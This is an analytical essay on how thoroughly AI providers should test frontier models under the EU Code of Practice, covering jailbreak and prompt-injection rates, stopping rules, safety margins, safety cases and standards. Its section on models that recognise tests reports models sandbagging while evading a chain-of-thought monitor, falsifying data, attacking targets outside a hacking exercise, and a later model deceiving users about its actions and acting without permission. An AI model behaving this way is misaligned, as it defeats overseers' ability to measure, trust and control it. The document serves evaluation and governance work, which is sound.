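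OpenAI uses this approach in one of its tests of Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A test of prompt injection instead uses an average. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an AI agent. OpenAI reports that the defence's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, an attacker would now need about 330 attempts for an even chance of getting through, up from about 18. That is a large improvement, but a program can make 330 attempts in minutes.

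The formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. A 1% average might mean that one request in a hundred always works and the others never do. Repeating a single request chosen at random a hundred times would then have only a 1% chance of success, although trying a hundred different requests could still work. Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. If each of the first 50 attempts has a 1% chance of success and learning from them raises the chance to 5% for each of the next 50, the probability of at least one success is about 95%.

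The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, so the best of 100 attempts is the right measure. A novice with 100 different laboratory protocols, of which one is correct, may not know which one to follow. In that case, the average quality of the answers may reflect the real risk better than the quality of the best one. A provider can also limit k by suspending accounts after suspicious requests. A limit of ten attempts would reduce the 63% in the example to about 10%, if attackers can't open more accounts.

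### Testing safeguards as deeply as the release relies on them

Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test safeguards at a breadth and depth appropriate to how much its judgement that the risk is acceptable depends on them. If a model can't help with a certain attack even without safeguards, its refusals hardly matter for that risk, so light testing may be enough. If another model could help with the attack and only a filter on its outputs prevents this, the filter needs thorough testing.

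Astra falls into the second group for cyber-attacks. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level, meaning it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing the model therefore depends heavily on its safeguards.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is not a failure rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI's jailbreak prompts come from programs designed to defeat earlier models, and the system card's jailbreak tests measure the model alone, without the classifiers and other protections used with it in deployment.

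Layers of protection complicate the calculation because they may not fail independently. If attacks get past the model 8.5% of the time and past a classifier 1% of the time, and the two layers fail independently, both fail on 0.085% of attempts. But attackers look for requests that defeat both, and a request in disguised language might do so far more often. Testing each layer separately helps engineers find the weak one, but only a test of the whole system can establish how often attacks get past both.

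Samwald and colleagues also require providers to take into account whether the safeguards work as planned, whether people have circumvented or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. No test before release can measure the last of these, because attackers keep working after release. OpenAI partly accounts for this by running regression tests, which check that known jailbreaks still fail, and a round-the-clock programme for responding to new ones. Regression tests can't find unknown weaknesses, however, so they should not count as new search effort.

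OpenAI took half the prompts in its static jailbreak test from an attack program that it had not used to generate training data. This precaution is sensible because a model trained against one attack program may learn to resist little beyond the kinds of prompts that program produces.

### Rules for stopping

A provider could fix a **budget** of time or money in advance. Managers can plan for it, an inspector can check it, and staff under pressure to release the model can't quietly shorten the testing. But spending the whole budget doesn't show that the search was good. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on a run with the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%, and only $18,817 on a run with a different harness, in which it scored 99.9%. A provider that used only the Standard harness could have spent more and still underestimated what Astra can do.

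A budget also doesn't specify how to divide the effort between runs. The Future of Life Institute's comparison mentions 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours in Google DeepMind's tests of machine-learning research, each adding up to about 32 hours. Many short runs suit tasks that depend on a lucky idea, but a model can't finish a task that needs 90 minutes of steady work in a 45-minute run, however many runs it gets.

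Another rule is to stop at a **plateau**, when more effort no longer improves the result much. This at least responds to what the testers find. The hard case is again Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize varied how much the model reasoned before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
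| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model scored over 96% with the other harness, even without reasoning. With the Standard harness, the last two steps added 4.5 and 3.4 percentage points, and a tester could reasonably have concluded that the model was approaching its limit below 70%. The plateau was real, but it depended on the harness as well as the model. A tester who had tried only the first two settings might even have concluded that reasoning made the model worse. The rule would be safer if it required a plateau with several substantially different methods, although nobody can list all the methods that might work.

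**Parity with a named attacker** is the rule closest to Appendix 3.2. The provider describes the attackers it is worried about and searches at least as well as they could. This ties the effort to the risk and gives the search a defensible stopping point.

Matching an attacker's effort can take a lot of staff time. Over three months, the ten professionals in the Code's security provisions would work about 650 person-days. A team of five testers with 20 business days has 100. Testers can make up some of the difference because they have better access. An attacker may spend weeks getting round refusals that a tester avoids by using the helpful-only version of the model. This advantage largely disappears in safeguard testing, because the team has to defeat the refusals.

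Parity is harder to achieve when an attacker can borrow someone else's work. Even if a provider's scenario involves an unskilled person acting alone, that person can copy a working jailbreak that a specialist has published. The provider should therefore match the best method the person could plausibly obtain, not just the person's own skills. In practice, this means searching at the level of skilled people who publish their results. Attackers' tools also improve after release, so parity on the release date may not last.

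A provider could instead stop testing after a set period with **no new findings**. This rule suits a long campaign of adversarial testing or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses. The Code lists competitive bug bounties among its measures for securing a provider's public-facing systems, and a provider can also use them to test a model's safeguards.

The period without a discovery should be measured in hours of skilled work, because a month without one may only mean that few people were looking. Suppose testers need 500 hours on average to find a serious weakness, and discoveries occur at random. They will go 100 hours without finding one about 82% of the time, so that is almost no reason to stop. They will go 1,500 hours without finding one only about 5% of the time. If 10,000 people each try for an hour on the first day after release, they will exceed that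 total, though most will be less skilled than the testers.

These hours are hard to count in bug bounties because companies pay for successful reports, and people who find nothing have little reason to say how long they tried. A low reward may also keep the best testers away. A company that wants to use a bounty as evidence should record how many people took part and for how long. As with random trials, it should restart the count after each repair.

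Finally, a provider could wait for **agreement between independent teams**. If two teams look for weaknesses separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many remain. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is missing. If only 2 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, and about 40 would be missing.

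The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If neither team finds anything, the method gives no estimate. If two teams had both run Astra at maximum effort with the Standard harness, they would probably have agreed on a score of about 63%, and neither would have learned that Astra could score over 98% with the other harness. Agreement is more convincing when the teams choose their own methods and tools.

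Parity seems the best starting point because it is the only one of these rules that starts from the risk. The others can help establish whether the provider has reached parity. A provider might specify the attacker, set a minimum number of skilled hours, use at least two different setups, and continue testing while any setup still produces serious findings. It should write down these choices beforehand and report the effort along with the result.

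A provider can also end a search early by conceding that its model has a dangerous capability and applying the safeguards for that level. OpenAI treats Astra as having "High" biological capability partly as a precaution, although it says further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. This approach saves the effort of trying to show that the model lacks the capability, but it increases the reliance on safeguards and therefore the amount of testing that Appendix 3.3 requires. The provider also still has to test for the next level up. OpenAI had to test whether Astra reached its "Critical" level in biology, and it describes several of the thresholds it used as preliminary.

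Whichever rule a provider uses, the decision to stop searching is temporary. In METR's template for a safety framework, the company repeats the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, a model has not changed since the last report. A new harness or a published jailbreak can make an earlier search inadequate sooner.

### Models that recognise tests

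All of these rules assume that a model behaves in tests roughly as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or follow rules that it would otherwise break. More testing then produces more misleading results. Scores might level off below the model's real ability, and two independent teams might agree because the model recognised both of their tests. The Code lists a model's ability to detect whether it is being evaluated among the possible sources of systemic risk.

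Current models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Apollo found such statements in 41.1% of its samples from Astra and 27.7% of those from GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%.

In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large sample, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether Astra would behave well, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and the testing period was short.

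Recognising a test does not always lead to better behaviour. The UK's AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, but AISI doesn't yet know how far this influenced its behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that the environment is simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated, then went outside their limits.

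Deliberate underperformance would be more damaging for capability tests. OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If the acceptance limit were 80%, that drop would turn a fail into a pass. OpenAI then told the models to avoid detection as well, and used a monitoring program to look for signs of underperformance in their chains of thought. The program caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.

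OpenAI told Astra to do this, so the experiment shows that Astra can do it, not that it is inclined to. The result still weakens one of the main defences, which is to read the chain of thought for signs that a model is holding back. Finding none is less reassuring than it used to be, because Astra can control what it writes there much better than earlier models could.

One answer from providers and evaluators is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, let Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them in a simulated workspace, and compared their behaviour. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases, a far lower rate than in Apollo's tests but well above the 0.76% in the original work. When another model had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for a perfect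 simulation.

OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only the tasks where neither model had written anything about a test. Astra had about 57% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. So the improvement doesn't seem to come only from cases where Astra openly recognised the simulation. The check can't exclude cases where a model recognised the simulation without writing that it had.

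Testers can also try further training, which is one of the examples in Appendix 3.2. If they train a model on correct answers to similar questions, a model that was holding back may begin to show what it knows. But testers may not have enough correct answers for the most dangerous tasks, and a model might also underperform during the training.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour and would probably notice worse. It credits OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use of the model, and its decision not to train the model on the contents of its chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it could have learned to avoid detection. A rule that ends testing when misbehaviour stops appearing would pass a model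 that hides its misbehaviour sooner than one that misbehaves openly. METR thinks conventional testing before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that has learned to hide, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell them apart.

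## Capability tiers, safety margins and comparison with an earlier model

Even a provider that suspects its model is hiding abilities must eventually make a decision based on the results it has. An acceptance criterion can help it judge whether it has tested enough. Once the provider has set a limit, it can stop testing when the result is clearly above or below that limit, even allowing for uncertainty.

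In the earlier example of an attack on an electricity distributor, the limit was a 50% success rate on hacking challenges. The closer the model's true success rate is to that limit, the more challenges are needed to show that it is below it. Suppose the provider wants an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 50%. It needs fewer than 20 challenges if the true rate is 20%, about 160 if it is 40%, and more than 600 if it is 45%.

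This calculation accounts only for the chance error from using a limited number of challenges. The Code uses a safety margin to account for a poor test setup and for improvements to the model after testing.

### Tiers and margins in the Code

Measure 4.1 requires each Signatory to define systemic risk tiers, which are levels of capability or risk that it uses to decide whether to proceed. Samwald and colleagues require the Signatory to define these tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, though it may add other metrics such as risk estimates. The tiers must also be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For risks outside the four that every Signatory must analyse, the Signatory may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

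The provider must describe in advance which safeguards it would need at each tier, and can release a model that has crossed a tier if those safeguards make the risk acceptable. The unreached tier ensures there is always another limit to test against. Otherwise, a model that had crossed every tier could become far more capable without any test result affecting the provider's decision.

The safety margin must be appropriate for the risk and take three kinds of uncertainty into account:

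- **The source of the risk:** the model may become more capable after the assessment.
- **The assessment:** the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- **The safeguards:** people may get round them or switch them off.

Under Measure 4.2, the provider may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so an inconclusive result is not enough for release.

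Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify this decision in its Model Report, with details of the margins. The provider must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the hacking tests, one condition might be that customers can spend much more than €200 on computation for each attempt. If that happens, the provider must update its report. If the provider itself makes the change, it must complete the new assessment before releasing it.

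### How the margin changes the answer

Suppose two providers each test a model on 240 hacking challenges, and each model solves 72 (30%). The 95% upper confidence bound is about 35%. Both providers use the 50% limit, and neither relies on safeguards for this claim, but they make different allowances for the other two kinds of uncertainty.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 50% | 50% |
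| Allowance for later improvement | 5 points | 10 points |
| Allowance for incomplete elicitation | 5 points | 10 points |
| Limit after the margin | 40% | 30% |
| Upper confidence limit of the result | 35% | 35% |
| Decision | Below the tier | Not shown to be below the tier |

More testing would probably not help Provider B. If the model's true success rate is 30%, extra challenges bring the upper confidence limit closer to 30% but not reliably below it. Provider A needed the large sample because 18 successes in 60 challenges, also 30%, would have given an upper limit of about 41%, which is just too high.

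Provider B could also pass by treating its allowances as independent random errors and taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The margin would then be about 14 points instead of 20, which would put the limit at about 36%, and the model's score would be below it. But incomplete elicitation always makes a score too low, so it doesn't cancel out as random errors can. Adding the allowances seems safer.

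Neither provider can derive its allowances from theory, so past errors are probably the best guide. When OpenAI changed two settings in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose by 25 points. An error of that size in a hacking test would have used up both providers' margins. The allowance for later improvement should also cover the period until the next assessment, which can be six months away for a Signatory's most capable models.

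The provider should fix its margin, like the sample size and the scoring rule, before it sees the result, but the Code only partly ensures this. The provider must describe its criteria in a Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk. A new Framework is due within four weeks of the provider notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release, so some test results may already exist. The provider must explain any later changes to the Framework in a changelog, so an official could at least see that a limit had moved. But the Code expressly asks for details of the margin only in the Model Report, which the provider completes after testing.

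### An undecided result

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on severe risks, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

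OpenAI had preliminary results from the previous few days and expert opinions when it began treating Astra much as if the model had crossed the threshold. It restricted network and tool access, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's chain of thought wherever Astra acted as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

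Repeating the same tests would not have settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. But OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, and the first part of the threshold is about unknown flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

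Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened an HTML file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is good evidence of a dangerous capability, but it's less clear that one browser and one operating system, even together with the V8 results, amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", so if Astra had failed against both targets, OpenAI would have had no obvious rule for how many more to try before concluding that the model was below the threshold.

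OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. The company had judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. So the threshold determined which safeguards Astra needed, not whether OpenAI could release it.

Treating an undecided result as a crossed tier is sensible when a missed danger would do much more harm than unnecessary precautions. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A provider that never resolved its doubts would impose such delays and interruptions on users of models that might not need the safeguards.

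OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its models with systemic risk under the AI Act, and OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. If OpenAI's cyber tiers under the Code also end at "Critical", Measure 4.1 requires the company to define a higher tier that Astra has not reached.

### What a capability score leaves out

Evaluation results alone don't measure risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) draw on ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to including safety in standards. Much like the AI Act, it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. They warn that new safety practices for advanced AI often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it. Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter.

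A model's success rate on hacking challenges does not measure the probability or severity of harm. Suppose five criminal groups a year each attempt one attack that would cause €200 million of damage if it succeeded. If access to a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 5%, the expected damage rises by €40 million a year. With 50 groups, it rises by €400 million, although the model and its test score are the same.

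Measure 3.4 requires Signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but these estimates can be qualitative, such as "moderate". Measure 4.1 allows Signatories to use risk estimates in their tiers but does not require it, so they can base their tiers on capability alone.

The best defence of this arrangement is that a capability tier is a proxy for risk in a specific scenario. Testers can't know before a release how many attackers there will be, but they can measure whether the model can perform a step that the attack depends on. If it can't, the model adds little risk through that scenario, however many attackers there are.

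The defence works much better for a model below a capability tier than for one above it. Once the model can perform the step, the risk depends on who has access, what they want to do and how well the safeguards work, and the capability score is little guide to any of these. OpenAI was in this position with Astra after 1 September and had to argue from its safeguards and access limits instead.

### Safety cases

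Engineers in safety-critical industries make such arguments in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

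In the example of the electricity distributor, the conclusion might be that the criminal group could not reliably carry out the attack with the model's help. It would rest on at least four claims:

- The model solves fewer than half of the hacking challenges.
- The challenges are no harder than the real attack.
- The testers got at least as much out of the model as the group could.
- The model will not improve by more than the safety margin before the next assessment.

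A threshold directly addresses only the first claim. A safety case requires evidence for all four and shows where more testing would help. Another 500 challenges would strengthen the first claim, but if the main doubt is about the second, the provider should compare its challenges with real power companies' networks. Testing is sufficient when the evidence supports every claim well enough to justify the conclusion, and no formula determines when that is.

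On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that AI developers should have a safety case, meaning structured safety documentation, before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

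A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review process. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond to it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. If a new finding might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately.

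The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment, so they are not a template for the release decision in the Code. OpenAI has since extended staged review. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

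Measure 7.2 already requires two elements of a safety case, the justification and the conditions under which it would lapse. It doesn't require anyone to argue against the justification. This is a gap because the people who write the justification often want to release the model and may not look hard for their weakest claim. A code could require a dissent report without setting any risk thresholds.

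### Models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference

A provider can also compare a new model with an earlier one. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was more deceptive about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, and it more often acted without the user's permission. OpenAI cancelled the new model's release.

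Appendix 2 of the Code instead uses comparison to reduce a provider's obligations. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model for a given risk, the provider does not have to get independent external evaluators to test it for that risk before release or give them free access to it afterwards. If this holds for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report. It still has to run benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office, but it no longer needs the external evaluators who might have noticed a mistake in that comparison.

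The new model must meet three conditions:

1. The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
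3. The provider knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

The first condition should exclude some new models even when their scores are identical to the reference model's. If the reference model is available only through a monitored service but anyone can download the new one, the scenario is different because criminals can remove the new model's safeguards on their own computers.

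The third condition should exclude a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, because its behaviour is worse than its predecessor's. But the condition applies only to differences the provider knows about or has reason to suspect. OpenAI found the problems through testing, and a provider that tested less might honestly report that it knew of none.

The second condition contains the main statistical problem. Suppose the reference model solves 30 of 100 challenges and the new model solves 40 of another 100. By the usual test, this difference is not statistically significant, because equally capable models would differ by at least this much about 14% of the time. A provider might be wrong to conclude from this that the two are similar. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a decrease of 3 percentage points to an increase of 23, so the new model could be much more capable.

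As in the biology trial, finding no significant difference is not evidence that there is none, and a weaker test is more likely to miss a real difference. If the true success rates are 30% and 45%, a test with 500 challenges for each model would almost certainly detect the difference. A test with 50 would detect it only about a third of the time, and one with 20 about a sixth. If "no significant difference" were enough for the exemption, a provider could improve its chances of qualifying by running fewer challenges.

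Samwald and colleagues seem to have anticipated this. They require a negligible margin of error, which a test with 20 challenges cannot achieve, and a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors. But they do not define "negligible" or name a statistical test.

Benchmarks that have become too easy create a similar problem. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so no later model can score higher, even if it is much better at hacking. A provider should not treat equal scores near the maximum as evidence that two models are similar, and such a benchmark is arguably no longer state of the art.

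### Non-inferiority testing

Drug researchers have a standard method for this problem, the **non-inferiority trial**. They set the largest acceptable disadvantage of a new drug in advance, then try to show that the true disadvantage is smaller. For AI models, the provider would start by assuming that the new model is more dangerous by at least a fixed amount, and could claim the exemption only if the data ruled this out.

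This reverses the incentive, because a small test has a wide confidence interval and so is less likely to rule out a dangerous increase. In the example with 30 and 40 successes, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the increase is about 21 points. If the largest acceptable increase were 5 points, the new model would not qualify.

The method requires many more tests. If both models have a true success rate of 30%, each needs about 1,040 challenges for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 5 points. For an increase of 10 points, about 260 each are enough. Using the same challenges for both models reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. If the models' outcomes differ on one challenge in five, about 500 shared challenges are enough to rule out the 5-point increase. Running that many is easy with automatically scored questions but very expensive with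 hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours.

The word "all" in the second condition makes this harder. If two identical models take ten noisy benchmarks, the new one has only about a one in a thousand chance of scoring no higher on any of them, ignoring ties. The condition is therefore nearly impossible to meet without an allowance for error. Even if an equally capable model has an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test on each benchmark, it has only an 11% chance of passing on all ten, assuming the benchmarks are independent. To raise this to 80%, each model would need to answer about 2,250 questions per benchmark at the 5-point limit.

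Separate tests for each risk suit Appendix 2 better than a single score combining the benchmarks, because a decline in mathematics could mask a large improvement in hacking in the combined score. A combined score would take fewer tests. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, but for the different purpose of deciding which models have high-impact capabilities under the Act.

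Another part of Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal would suit Appendix 2 better. The enforcement authority would choose the reference model, and a group of experts would oversee the choice of benchmarks. Under Appendix 2, the provider makes both choices and benefits if its new model scores low. Because of that incentive, their recommended measures against companies that deliberately underperform on benchmarks would also be useful here.

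The risk scenario should determine the largest acceptable increase. If a rise from 30% to 35% would make no practical difference to the criminal group, a limit of 5 percentage points may be reasonable. The same rise could matter a great deal if it brought the model to a risk tier.

### Old reference models and chains of small increases

A safe reference model must normally have completed the Code's full risk assessment and been found to have acceptable risks, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the safety chapter was published in July 2025 is exempt from these requirements. The provider must also know the model well enough to make the comparison, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

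The chapter doesn't explain this exception. One plausible reason is that without it, there would have been no reference models when the Code began. Years of use are also some evidence of safety, particularly for harms that people would notice. But an older model may never have had a thorough assessment, and a lack of known problems is weak evidence if nobody looked for them. The exception probably matters mostly for small, cheap models that match an older one, because the most advanced new models are much more capable than those of early 2025.

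Repeated comparisons could also let risk increase gradually. Suppose the provider may disregard increases of up to 3 percentage points, and each new model scores 3 points higher than the last. If each model could serve as the reference for the next, ten releases could raise the success rate from 20% to the 50% limit without a full assessment. Statisticians call the equivalent problem in drug trials "biocreep".

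Appendix 2.1 seems to prevent this, because a reference model released after the Code must have completed the full process. The Code implies that a similarly safe model has not completed that process, because it refers elsewhere to the parts from which such a model was exempt. The provider would then have to compare every new model with the original reference, and the total increase could not exceed 3 points.

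A provider could argue that a model exempted from external evaluation can still be a reference for another model. The duty to use external evaluators includes an exemption for similarly safe models, so a provider that relied on it has arguably done everything the process required. The AI Office could remove the doubt by stating that exempted models can't be references.

Even under the stricter reading, the provider can fully assess a later model and make it the new reference. This raises the baseline, but only after the provider has compared the model with its risk tiers, which stay fixed across releases unless the provider changes them.

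A reference model can also lose its status, for example when a new jailbreak shows that its risks are unacceptable. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. If the new model has the same weakness, the provider should not wait that long, because Measure 4.2 still requires it to act once it can no longer regard the new model's risks as acceptable.

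## What a harmonised standard could fix about testing

The Code leaves providers to set most of the numbers that sufficient testing depends on, including what counts as a "negligible" margin of error. Technical standards routinely contain such numbers, so a harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models could supply some of them. No such standard exists yet, but the EU's standards for high-risk AI systems show how one might be developed and how long that could take.

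### How a harmonised standard is made

The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It has six steps:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks a recognised standards body for a standard and specifies which legal requirements it should cover.
2. **Drafting.** For AI, experts write the text in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. National standards bodies appoint the experts.
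3. **Public enquiry.** Anyone with an interest can comment on the finished draft through the national bodies.
4. **Formal vote.** The members of CEN and CENELEC vote on the text, and the two bodies then publish it.
5. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request.
6. **Citation.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard its legal effect.

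Commission officials attend the drafting meetings but don't write or vote. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The AI standards have taken longer than planned. The Commission first requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. That month, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the work would probably continue into 2026. The Commission had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed their technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

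In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The standard gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, the quality management duty for high-risk systems, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026)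 notes. Article 17 requires providers of these systems to have testing procedures and to specify how often they test, but it doesn't set an amount of testing.

None of this work covers the evaluation duties in Article 55. In 2025, the European Commission replaced its first request for standards with one whose title limits it to high-risk systems. The Commission lists ten areas in which it has asked for standards, including risk management, accuracy and robustness, all of which concern AI systems or their providers rather than general-purpose models. It appears to have made no separate request for Article 55.

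### Process, test methods and performance limits

Standards can regulate quite different things. Medical devices, a long-established field of EU product law, provide a clear example of each.

EN ISO 14971 prescribes a process for managing risk. The manufacturer must identify hazards, estimate the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and check that its precautions work. The manufacturer must also set the criteria for acceptable risk, which the standard doesn't specify.

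EN ISO 11737-1 covers a **test method** for estimating how many microorganisms are on a device before sterilisation. Two laboratories that follow it should get comparable counts, though the standard does not set a maximum count.

EN 556-1 sets a **performance limit**. A manufacturer may label a device "sterile" only if the probability that a living microorganism remains on it is at most one in a million.

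Manufacturers show this by measuring how quickly a treatment kills resistant microorganisms and extrapolating, rather than by testing three million devices. Suppose each minute of treatment kills 90% of the survivors, and a device starts with 1,000 microorganisms. After three minutes, one is left on average. After nine, the expected number is one survivor per million devices. The extrapolation is credible because microbiologists understand the process well and can check the early part of the curve.

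AI testers have no comparable law, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare model behaviour were too low about a third of the time. A standard could set the same one-in-a-million limit for AI models, but testers would lack the kind of evidence that makes the limit workable for sterile devices.

### Where a testing goal would fit

A complete testing goal has a risk scenario, a claim, a model version with its tools, a metric, a limit and a level of confidence. The three kinds of standard could supply different parts of it.

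| Kind of standard | What it could fix for a general-purpose model | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A duty to write a complete goal before testing and to record any change | The content of the goal |
| Test method | The model version and tools, the metric, the scoring and the statistics for a named scenario | The limit and perhaps the required confidence |
| Performance limit | The highest acceptable result on a specified test | Risks that the test doesn't measure |

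A process standard would be the easiest to write and the least likely to go out of date. It could restore the requirement from the second draft of the Code that each evaluation's target be "testable and quantifiable". But providers could still set very different limits for the same test.

A method standard could do more. For tests of network break-ins, it could require testers to use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, calculate the sample size beforehand, treat variants of one template as related, and report the score with refusals counted both ways. It could also require a non-inferiority test whenever a provider claims a new model is similar to an old one. These rules would make it much harder to get a favourable result from a weak test, though they wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. This seems the most useful kind of standard for Article 55, at least for risks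 that testers already know how to measure.

A performance limit would settle the most but is the hardest to justify. If the standard required a success rate below 50% on eight-hour hacking challenges, an inspector could easily apply that limit. But a capability score alone doesn't measure risk, and the standard would also have to state what happens when a model exceeds the limit.

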